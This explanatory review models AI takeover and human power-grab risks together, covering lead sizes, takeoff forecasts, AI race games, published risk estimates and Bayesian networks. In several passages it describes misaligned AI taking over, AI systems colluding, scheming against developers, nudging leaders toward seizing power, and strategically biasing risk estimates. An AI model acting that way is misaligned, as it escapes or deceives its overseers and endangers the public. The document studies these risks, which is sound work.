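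Even estimates in months depend on method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to date a laggard's model: matching it with the next frontier model above it, matching it with the next one below, or comparing smooth trend lines. The first two err in opposite directions because companies release models in jumps, and the essay favors the trend lines. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have lagged the best closed models by four months, or 8 index points. But it has also measured the frontier's trend at 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months.

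The gaps between the leading American companies are smaller, and the lead changes hands. Relative to the trend on Epoch's index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each been slightly ahead at some times since 2024 and six or seven months behind at others. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong companies in China. Few people had heard of DeepSeek before it broke through in early 2025, so the runner-up that matters may be a company that gets little attention.

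So L in the formula is probably close to zero for any single project. The seven-month lead belongs to a country, and its companies could use it for safety work only if they all slowed down together. That would give them time without any one of them gaining power over the others. With a seven-month lead, the formula gives an AI takeover risk of 9.3 percent and, at w = 1, a total risk of 14.4 percent. If the companies slowed down together, the total might be closer to 9.3 percent, though their government would still be ahead of other governments.

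Such a slowdown would also change the gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the useful number is how large the lead would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that China builds from its own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, purchased training environments and the use of American models. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it plausibly matters a lot and is comparatively easy to fix. If much of China's progress depends on American models, a pause with tight security would slow China too, and seven months of lead might allow more than seven months of safety work, though it would allow less if security were poor.

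Forethought weighed these forces in April 2025 and expected the number of frontier projects to fall, because training costs were rising 2.5-fold a year and AI might soon speed up its own development. It also listed reasons the number might rise, including theft, higher profits and a threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. It expected followers to take one or two years to match the frontier. The four-month lag of open models suggests that imitation has been faster so far.

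### How fast takeoff might be

The best recent evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on eleven weeks its staff spent inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers. Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

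Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The difference also matters for lead size, because a company moving at twice the old rate would gain a year's worth of ordinary progress every year on a rival still moving at the old rate, unless the rival copied the company's work.

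Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Four days later, the AI Futures Project reached a similar view in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that AI is now making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November.

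They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their simplest extrapolations put the AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, puts it in February 2027. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and maybe its weights, so the leader in the fast takeoff they expect might not keep its lead.

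These forecasts change substantially. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their group's *AI 2027* scenario. That pace suggested a takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later allowing for slower growth in computing power. By July the figure was about 75 percent, and in November the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone using a takeoff forecast in a joint model should probably use a wide range and expect to revise it.

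Some researchers doubt that the feedback has begun. *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) is a September interview with Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI about figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. Denain was struck that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling every month, but he thought this might partly reflect what OpenAI chose to count, and he did not see strong evidence of an intelligence explosion within six months. The interview predates METR's findings, which are better evidence than the figures Denain had.

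Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it could be exactly right and still be little evidence of whether AI can choose which research to do.

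They also argue that the slow adaptation of people and organisations will limit the pace of social change more than AI's abilities will. If an advantage in AI takes twice as long to turn into power, the 24 in the formula becomes 48. With w = 1, the best lead is then 17 months and the lowest risk falls from 11.7 to 7.7 percent, even if AI improves at the same rate. But slow adaptation may protect against coups less than it protects jobs or hospitals. Plotters need AI to work in only a few places, such as an army's drones or the networks that control them, and a hacker can reach some of those places without waiting for any institution to adapt.

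## Race games with a winner's advantage and a loss-of-control cost

The formula for the best lead size assumed that only the leading project chooses how much time to spend on safety. Its rivals choose too, and each project's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Game theory studies such situations. In a race game, every player wants to build advanced AI first, precautions slow a player down, and neglecting them can lead to a loss of control that harms everyone. Modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

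### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a game that much later work builds on. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

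A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e is 0 when teams don't care who succeeds and 1 when a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution gains one point, while capabilities can differ by up to ten. If µ is 0.5, that one point is more than the largest possible difference in capability.

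Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s whoever wins and the team values its own success more than a rival's by e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut only adds ε to the risk that the AI fails. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

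If each team knows only its own capability x, weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must drop its own safety to s − Δ. Its payoff is then s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

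| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster when µ is low |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) |

µ is "low" when even the most capable possible winner would choose less than total safety. Slightly longer formulas cover higher values of µ. With µ = 2, the chance of disaster is as follows.

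| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. But extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

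More surprisingly, the race is never more dangerous, and is usually much safer, when teams know nothing about capabilities. Current rivals can compare their models on public benchmarks, which puts them nearer the bottom row of the table than the top. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is still much harder to count than planes or missiles, but they see this as a danger, because two states that misjudge the balance of power may both expect to win a war. Uncertainty that makes a race safer could therefore also make a crisis between states more dangerous.

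Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower the risk by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. A merger also puts the best systems in fewer hands, which the game does not count as a cost. The game also sets the payoff at 0 for a disaster and 1 for success, so it cannot represent a disaster that is many times worse than winning is good.

### Pausing or racing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* removes that limit. It models two states, a front-runner and a laggard, competing to build superintelligence, and describes their situation with four quantities.

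- The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead. It combines such things as computing power and research progress, and is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the other state then gets 1 − W. At W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states if the winner loses control. C can be greater than 1, which makes the catastrophe a bigger loss than winning is a gain.
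- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what superintelligence requires. When σ is large, being ahead is a poor guide to who will win.

Each state either pauses, which sets its safety level s at 1, or races, which sets it at 0.85. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15 percent chance of losing control. "Pausing" here is closer to taking full precautions than to abstaining permanently, since one state still wins even if both pause.

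If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the states are level and approaches 1 as the lead grows. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ, and its chance of winning rises from P to

P/(P + (1 − P)exp(−B))

A state's expected payoff is then

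P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. C appears in both brackets because a loss of control harms the loser as much as the winner.

Comparing these payoffs shows when each state would rather pause, and the answers define four "worlds".

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |
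| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and both race otherwise |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |

Subversion, in which the laggard races while the front-runner pauses, happens only when one state has a lead. Suppose that the winner's advantage W is 1, that the front-runner would win 90 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, and that a state racing alone against an equal would win 80 percent of the time. The laggard can then raise its chance of winning from 10 to 31 percent by racing while the front-runner pauses. If the loss-of-control cost C is between 0.7 and 3.5, the laggard finds this worth the risk, but the front-runner still prefers to pause. Above 3.5 both pause, and below 0.7 both race.

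A clear lead therefore makes a safe outcome possible at loss-of-control costs where equal rivals would need to trust each other. This agrees with the finding that a lead gives the front-runner more time. The game doesn't model what a front-runner might do to everyone else with its lead, so it includes no reason to prefer a shorter lead.

### A threshold worked by hand

Suppose the states are level, a state racing alone wins 80 percent of the time, and the winner takes everything (W = 1). This corresponds to σ of about 0.11.

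If both pause, each wins half the time and gets nothing otherwise, so the expected payoff is 0.5. If one races alone, it wins 80 percent of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. When it loses, its careful rival has won safely and it gets nothing. Its expected payoff is

0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.68 − 0.12C

Pausing is at least as good when 0.5 ≥ 0.68 − 0.12C, or C ≥ 1.5. A mutual pause is therefore stable only if each state considers a loss of control at least 1.5 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

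If W is 0.7, the loser of a safe race keeps 0.3. The payoff from a mutual pause rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The payoff from racing alone rises less, to 0.74 − 0.12C, because a lone racer loses only 20 percent of the time. The threshold for C drops to 0.75.

With these numbers, the threshold for C is 2.5W − 1 for any W, so rivals can agree on safety more easily when winning brings less power. When W is 0.4 or less, neither state has a reason to break a mutual pause even if C is zero.

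C represents loss of control, the race-game counterpart of AI takeover. W represents the power that controlled AI gives its holder over everyone else, which also makes a human takeover possible. Reducing W should lower both risks, since the winner can do less harm and the players have less reason to risk losing control in order to win. A model of only one risk would leave out one of these effects.

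The 15 percent is an assumption that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases on surveys. In these, median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often about 5 percent, while 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of similarly bad outcomes. The surveys ask how dangerous AI is, not how much danger racing adds. If racing carries a 5 percent risk, the model's threshold at W = 1 rises from 1.5 to about 2.7. If it carries a 30 percent risk, the threshold falls to about 0.56, although racing then also increases speed more.

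The model also assumes that a state that pauses never loses control. If pausing left a 5 percent risk of losing control and a lone racer still won 80 percent of the time, the threshold would be about 2.6. States might then race partly because pausing wouldn't reduce the risk enough.

### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

So far a bigger catastrophe has made racing less attractive. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way it makes no difference. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, each player loses D. If it is safe, the player who waited gets a share S of its value. The payoffs are

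Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Waiting: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player is first or second, so it cancels when the player compares the two. A player would therefore rather be first whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", in which players rush to deploy an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off.

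For example, let I = 1, π = 0.85, D = 20 and S = 0. Players race to be first if the AGI is worth more than 1.18, but deploying it is worthwhile only above 4.71. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 8.2 and doesn't change the first, so the suicide region grows.

This result differs from the threshold for C because the two games make different assumptions about whether waiting can still reduce the risk. In Tan's game, a player who waits sees the rival deploy an equally dangerous AGI, so waiting prevents nothing. In the game of pausing and racing, the rival may also pause, and even a state that pauses alone might still win with a safer system. If the states are level and W = 1, pausing is the better reply to a racing rival once C reaches 7.5.

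Tan draws the same distinction with a game from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, stable cooperation is possible if the cost of misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage, but the players choose before the race begins. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, also finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

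The models agree much more about the prize. In Tan's game, a larger share S for the player who waited makes it less urgent to be first. The suicide region closes when the two thresholds are equal, which happens when S reaches X/(I + 2X), where X = (1 − π)D. In the example, X = 3, so the region closes at a share of 3/7, or about 43 percent. Raising S has much the same effect as lowering W.

The race gets worse when each player believes it is more cautious than its rival. If a player thinks its AGI would be safe with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.80, it expects that deploying first would reduce the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. With D = 20, this reduction is worth 1, which equals the whole cost of deploying, so the player would rush to deploy an AGI of almost any value. Tan calls this bonus the "saviour premium". Both players can believe they are the safer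 one, though at most one of them can be right.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from such a game and revises the payoffs in three steps. Each row below gives one state's payoff.

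| Version of the game | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The case for the second row is a list of five catastrophic risks.

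1. Misaligned AGI takes over.
2. A person or group uses aligned AGI to dominate the world for malevolent ends.
3. A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
4. Rapid advances cause one disruption after another until societies collapse beyond recovery.
5. Gradual disempowerment happens even though each AI system does what people want.

Solving alignment would remove only the first risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that any of the five could arise long after someone builds the first AGI. They treat the risks as largely separate because each rests on different assumptions, but acknowledge that some may be negatively related. For instance, learning that misaligned AI won't take over could make misuse more likely, as in the worked table.

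The third row reflects the doubts already described about whether a lead would be decisive, since rivals can steal models or sabotage projects. An intelligence explosion could create a much larger lead, but it would also raise the risk of losing control, and a state that loses control of its AI gets no strategic advantage from its lead.

That point also matters for the game of pausing and racing, which treats W and the 15 percent as unrelated. If winner-takes-all outcomes come mainly from very fast takeoffs, a high W should go with a high risk of losing control. A high W raises the threshold for C and a high risk lowers it, so the states with the most to gain from winning might also have the most reason to stop.

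Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers. By that standard, the second row changes nothing, since 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is still more than 0. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state could still choose it without regret. A mutual pause is stable only in the last row, so their conclusion depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation.

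The last row is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, and matches the Trust world. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman reach the same structure by working out what the assumptions behind the case for racing imply. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack before it is finished. It must also arrive very quickly, or others would catch up, which leaves little time to make it controllable. And whoever controls it could overpower their own country as well as foreign ones. In Katzke and Futerman's game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

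With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification needn't be perfect, as long as it keeps each side's confidence above a threshold like this. The threshold depends on the stakes. The next table gives the required confidence in the game of pausing and racing, for equal states and a lone racer that wins 80 percent of the time.

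| Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C | Confidence needed if W = 1 | Confidence needed if W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No confidence is enough | 80% |
| 2 | 73% | 37% |
| 3 | 43% | 18% |
| 5 | 15% | None, since pausing is best anyway |

At C = 2, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the confidence a state needs. A treaty with mediocre inspections that would otherwise collapse might then hold.

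Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that when one state races, its rival becomes more likely to race, an effect the payoffs don't include. They doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials who plan as if a race were certain could cause one.

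The decision to race also depends on how bad a state considers its rival's domination compared with extinction. To show why a rational state might race, Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will build it. But if China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, holding back carries an 18 percent risk of domination and a 2 percent risk of extinction. The expected loss is then 0.18w + 0.02, where w is how bad domination is if extinction counts as 1. This is less than the 0.10 expected loss from building when w is below about 0.44, so leaders who hold that view of domination should hold back.

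### Coups inside the winner

The players in these games are whole states or teams, and a state that wins safely gets the same payoff whether an elected government, a general or a company's chief executive holds the AI. The games therefore leave out coups inside the winning country. Katzke and Futerman discuss this danger at length and argue that a race adds to it by requiring speed and secrecy, but their payoff table has only one number for each state in each outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists "nested games" inside countries among its limitations, with the example of a ruling party that wants to win the next election.

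A leader who expects to use the AI to seize power at home has a stronger incentive to race. Suppose this leader gets an extra private benefit g from a safe victory, while the other payoffs stay the same. With equal states, W = 1 and a lone racer that wins 80 percent of the time, a mutual pause gives the leader 0.5(1 + g) and racing alone gives 0.68(1 + g) − 0.12C. The leader prefers a mutual pause only if C exceeds 1.5(1 + g). If personal power doubles the value of winning (g = 1), the catastrophe has to be more than three times as bad as a normal victory is good. The prospect of a coup can therefore raise the risk of an AI takeover even if no coup takes place.

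In these games, the winner's domination also counts as a gain. A safe victory gives the winner 1 and the loser 1 − W, and the winner gets 1 whether it shares the benefits of AI with the world or rules it by force. W measures only how much worse off the rival is, and the other countries, where most people live, have no payoff. Tan partly addresses this with a social planner who counts the catastrophe's cost to both players, 2D instead of D, and would always wait longer than the competitors do. But the planner's calculation includes no separate cost for what a safe winner might do with its power.

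### A term for world risk

To turn a race game into a model of world risk, a modeller has to add a cost for safe victories that end in human takeover. Let A be the probability that the winner loses control, h the probability that a safe victory leads to a human takeover, and w the severity weight. If every loss of control counts as an AI takeover, which somewhat overstates the danger, the expected loss for the world is

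A + w × h × (1 − A)

The factor 1 − A appears because a human takeover requires AI that somebody controls. The states' payoffs still determine whether they race, and so determine A. The new expression only measures how bad the result is for everyone.

A modeller must also decide which outcomes h covers. If a democracy wins the race and then dominates other countries, its own citizens may keep their vote while billions of foreigners have none. Under the definition used, this counts as human takeover only if one person or a small group ends up with the power.

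In an example with invented numbers, h is 0.3W because a winner with less advantage has less opportunity to seize lasting power. Both states put C at 1.2. They are evenly matched, and a state that races alone wins 80 percent of the time. When W is 1, the threshold for C is 1.5, so both race. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the threshold to 0.75, so both can pause if they trust each other enough.

| Case | AI takeover | Human takeover | Expected loss, w = 1 |
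|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, both race | 15.0% | 25.5% | 40.5% |
| W = 0.7, both still race | 15.0% | 17.9% | 32.9% |
| W = 0.7, both pause | 0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Limiting the winner's advantage reduces the expected loss by 7.7 points even if the states keep racing. If they also pause, the loss falls by another 11.9 points. An analysis that counted only loss of control would show no benefit in the second row and would attribute a 15-point reduction to the pause.

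The pause is worth less than 15 points because it raises the probability of human takeover from 17.9 to 21.0 percent. Successful alignment research also raises this probability in the worked table.

This side effect depends on h being the same whether the states race or pause. A race would probably make insiders harder to watch, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give. If racing raised h from 21 percent to 25 percent or more, pausing would lower both risks.

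## Estimates, causal networks and simulations

The race game's 15 percent chance of losing control comes from surveys about a different question, and the probabilities in the worked table are invented. A joint model needs better numbers. Some people have published their own guesses, and a few researchers have built models that calculate a risk from its components.

### Published estimates

In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed that there is about a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years. He thought existing political trends, ignoring AI, would give a chance of maybe 2 percent. He didn't estimate the chance for the next five years, but he could imagine AI automating AI research within three years and a few people controlling superintelligent AI a year later.

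The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a much higher figure for a different event. It puts 55 to 65 percent on a "stable autocracy" within 20 years, in which at most ten entities hold more than 60 percent of effective global economic power and democratic means cannot reverse this. It also gives 15 percent to competing autocracies, 10 percent to a sudden surge of public awareness, 10 percent to physical limits on AI and 15 percent to reform that arrives in time. These figures add up to between 105 and 115 percent, but the outcomes may overlap, since physical limits could slow concentration without preventing it.

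Estimates of both risks are more useful when they come from the same person, because at least the assumptions stay the same. In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, one participant put the probability of gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration with a loss of democracy at about 40 percent. They put scheming, in which AI secretly works against its developers, at 20 percent, and a direct AI takeover at perhaps 10 percent once developers had taken precautions.

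In a 2021 survey, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among the ways it could have happened. On average, the researchers assigned 16 percent to a single superintelligent system taking over, 16 percent to many influence-seeking systems doing so, 18 percent to a gradual loss of human influence as AI pursues targets that are easy to measure, 26 percent to war and misuse combined, and 25 percent to everything else.

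| Who | Event | Estimate | Place and period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup | about 10% | United States, 30 years | None stated |
| *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Stable autocracy of ten or fewer entities | 55–65% | World, 20 years | None stated |
| Debate participant | Disempowerment or extreme concentration | about 40% | Not stated | None stated |
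| Debate participant | Direct AI takeover | about 10% | Not stated | After precautions |
| 2021 survey | AI takeover in one of three scenarios | 49% | Not stated | AI has caused an existential catastrophe |
| 2021 survey | War or misuse | 26% | Not stated | AI has caused an existential catastrophe |

These figures can't go directly into the worked table. Davidson's 10 percent covers one country and includes coups that might not last, while the debate participant's 10 percent covers the world, so their sum of 20 percent isn't the probability of any particular event. The participant's 40 percent combines power held by people with power held by AI systems, so it doesn't fit either column.

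Converting estimates between time horizons is also hard because the annual risk may not be constant. If the risk of a US coup were the same every year, 10 percent over 30 years would mean 0.35 percent a year and 6.8 percent over 20 years. But Davidson expects society to pass through a dangerous period, probably within a single four-year presidential term, after which AI that protects the balance of power could make coups rarer than they are now. If that period were certain to come in the next decade, the 20-year and 30-year figures would both be about 10 percent.

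The survey's percentages assume that an existential catastrophe happens, so they have to be multiplied by the probability of one to give absolute risks. If that probability were 20 percent, the risk would be 9.8 percent for AI takeover and 5.2 percent for war or misuse. The second figure still wouldn't directly measure the risk of power concentration, because it includes wars that aren't takeovers and some respondents may not have counted a stable dictatorship as an existential catastrophe.

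None of these sources gives the numbers that a joint model needs most, such as the chance of a successful coup if the AI is misaligned. Some arguments do include conditional estimates. One participant in the disempowerment debate thought that power would almost certainly become concentrated if China won the AI race, and that this was less likely if the United States won. Another replied that a winner's behaviour depends more on the size of its advantage than on which country it is. Both conditioned on who wins, but the worked table also requires estimates conditional on whether the winner's AI obeys.

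### A network for both takeovers

A Bayesian network is a diagram used to record and combine conditional probabilities. Each uncertain quantity is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its values, given each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of a complete history, in which every node has a value.

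For the two takeovers, a small network would have five nodes.

1. Takeoff speed is fast or slow. Nothing in the diagram causes it, so it needs one probability.
2. Lead size is long or short, which needs one more.
3. Misalignment (M) depends on speed and lead. These have four combinations, so it needs four probabilities.
4. Concentrated access (K) depends on the same two causes and also needs four.
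5. The outcome is an AI takeover, a human takeover or neither. It depends on M and K, and needs two probabilities for each of their four combinations, or eight in all.

The diagram therefore needs 18 probabilities. An analyst who assumed nothing about what causes what would need 47, one fewer than the 48 possible histories. The diagram needs fewer because it leaves out some arrows. For example, it has no arrow from speed to the outcome, so a fast takeoff affects the outcome only by making M and K more likely. This assumption is doubtful, since speed might also help whoever tries to seize power. Adding arrows from speed and lead to the outcome would raise the count to 42.

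In the following example, each speed and each lead has a probability of one half, and the outcome probabilities come from the worked table. The other numbers are invented.

| Takeoff | Lead | P(M) | P(K) | AI takeover | Human takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Long | 0.30 | 0.75 | 15.75% | 17.75% | 33.5% |
| Fast | Short | 0.50 | 0.35 | 20.25% | 7.75% | 28.0% |
| Slow | Long | 0.10 | 0.35 | 4.05% | 12.55% | 16.6% |
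| Slow | Short | 0.30 | 0.15 | 10.35% | 6.35% | 16.7% |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.40 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 23.7% |

The averages exactly match the original table because, with these numbers, the opposite effects of speed and lead on the correlation between M and K cancel. In a slow takeoff, a longer lead barely changes the total, but it roughly doubles the risk of human takeover and cuts the risk of AI takeover by more than half.

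A network also allows inference from effects to causes. Suppose tests show that the most capable AI is misaligned. Fast takeoffs account for two-thirds of the histories in which it is misaligned, so the chance that takeoff is fast rises from 50 to 67 percent. The chance of a long lead falls from 50 to 33 percent. These changes have opposite effects on the probability of concentrated access, which stays at 40 percent.

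For an analyst who already knew that the lead was long, however, misalignment would mainly be evidence of a fast takeoff, so it would raise the probability of concentrated access from 55 to 65 percent. If the analyst instead knew that takeoff was fast, misalignment would be evidence of a short lead and would lower the probability from 55 to 50 percent.

Some of Davidson's comments in The Cognitive Revolution interview are relevant to how many nodes a causal network should have. He thinks that if one company's training method produces misaligned AI, other companies' methods probably do too, so perhaps ten different AIs might collude. He considers one chief executive planting a secret loyalty much weaker evidence that others have done the same.

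Suppose each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of a problem. If the cause is entirely shared, there is a 10 percent chance that all five have the problem. If the companies are independent, the chance that at least two have it is about 8 percent, and the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. A single node for the whole industry may be reasonable for misalignment, but secret loyalties probably need one for each company.

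Davidson also lists signs that a coup is becoming more likely, such as a wider gap between the best AI and what the public can use, more automation in the military, and less oversight of how companies and officials use dangerous capabilities. In a network, these would be additional observable nodes, and observing them would update the probability of K just as a failed alignment test updates the probability of M.

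Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard network can't contain loops. This problem probably has one, since M and K may each make the other more likely. Davidson doubts that misaligned AI would need to persuade leaders to want power, but finds it very plausible that it would nudge someone who already does. The usual remedy for loops is to give each year its own nodes, so that M and K in one year each affect the other in the next. If each depends on both of the previous year's values, every yearly step needs eight more probabilities, unless the analyst assumes that the probabilities are the same every year.

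### Asking experts for the numbers

The most developed attempt to fill in such networks for AI is about cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack, such as ransomware against small companies. It uses a six-step method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025).

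1. Choose a scenario by specifying an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does.
3. Estimate each quantity for a world without useful AI, using past cases and threat reports.
4. Pick an indicator of AI ability, such as the hardest task that an AI can complete on a cybersecurity benchmark.
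5. Ask experts what each quantity would be at each level of the indicator.
6. Draw random samples from the experts' answers to get a range for the annual damage.

An attack consists of several stages, such as breaking in and stealing passwords. For each stage, an expert estimates the chance of success, given the AI's benchmark level and success at the previous stage. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the whole attack works, if experts take "the previous stage succeeded" to mean that every earlier stage did too. The benchmark node is a common cause of success at every stage.

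The cyber study shows how much work this takes. Of the 43 experts approached, nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence for each of the 50 combinations. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second round of estimates.

At the same level of detail, each expert would have to give 72 numbers per round for the 18 probabilities in the takeover network. The third step would also be much harder. Past coups offer some basis for a baseline without AI, like Davidson's 2 percent, but there have been no AI takeovers to count.

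Even in a familiar field, some experts gave strange answers. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same value for every level of difficulty. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and its estimate of total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human one. Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular, and that more capable systems might bias their answers strategically. This is a particular worry when estimating the chance that AI is misaligned.

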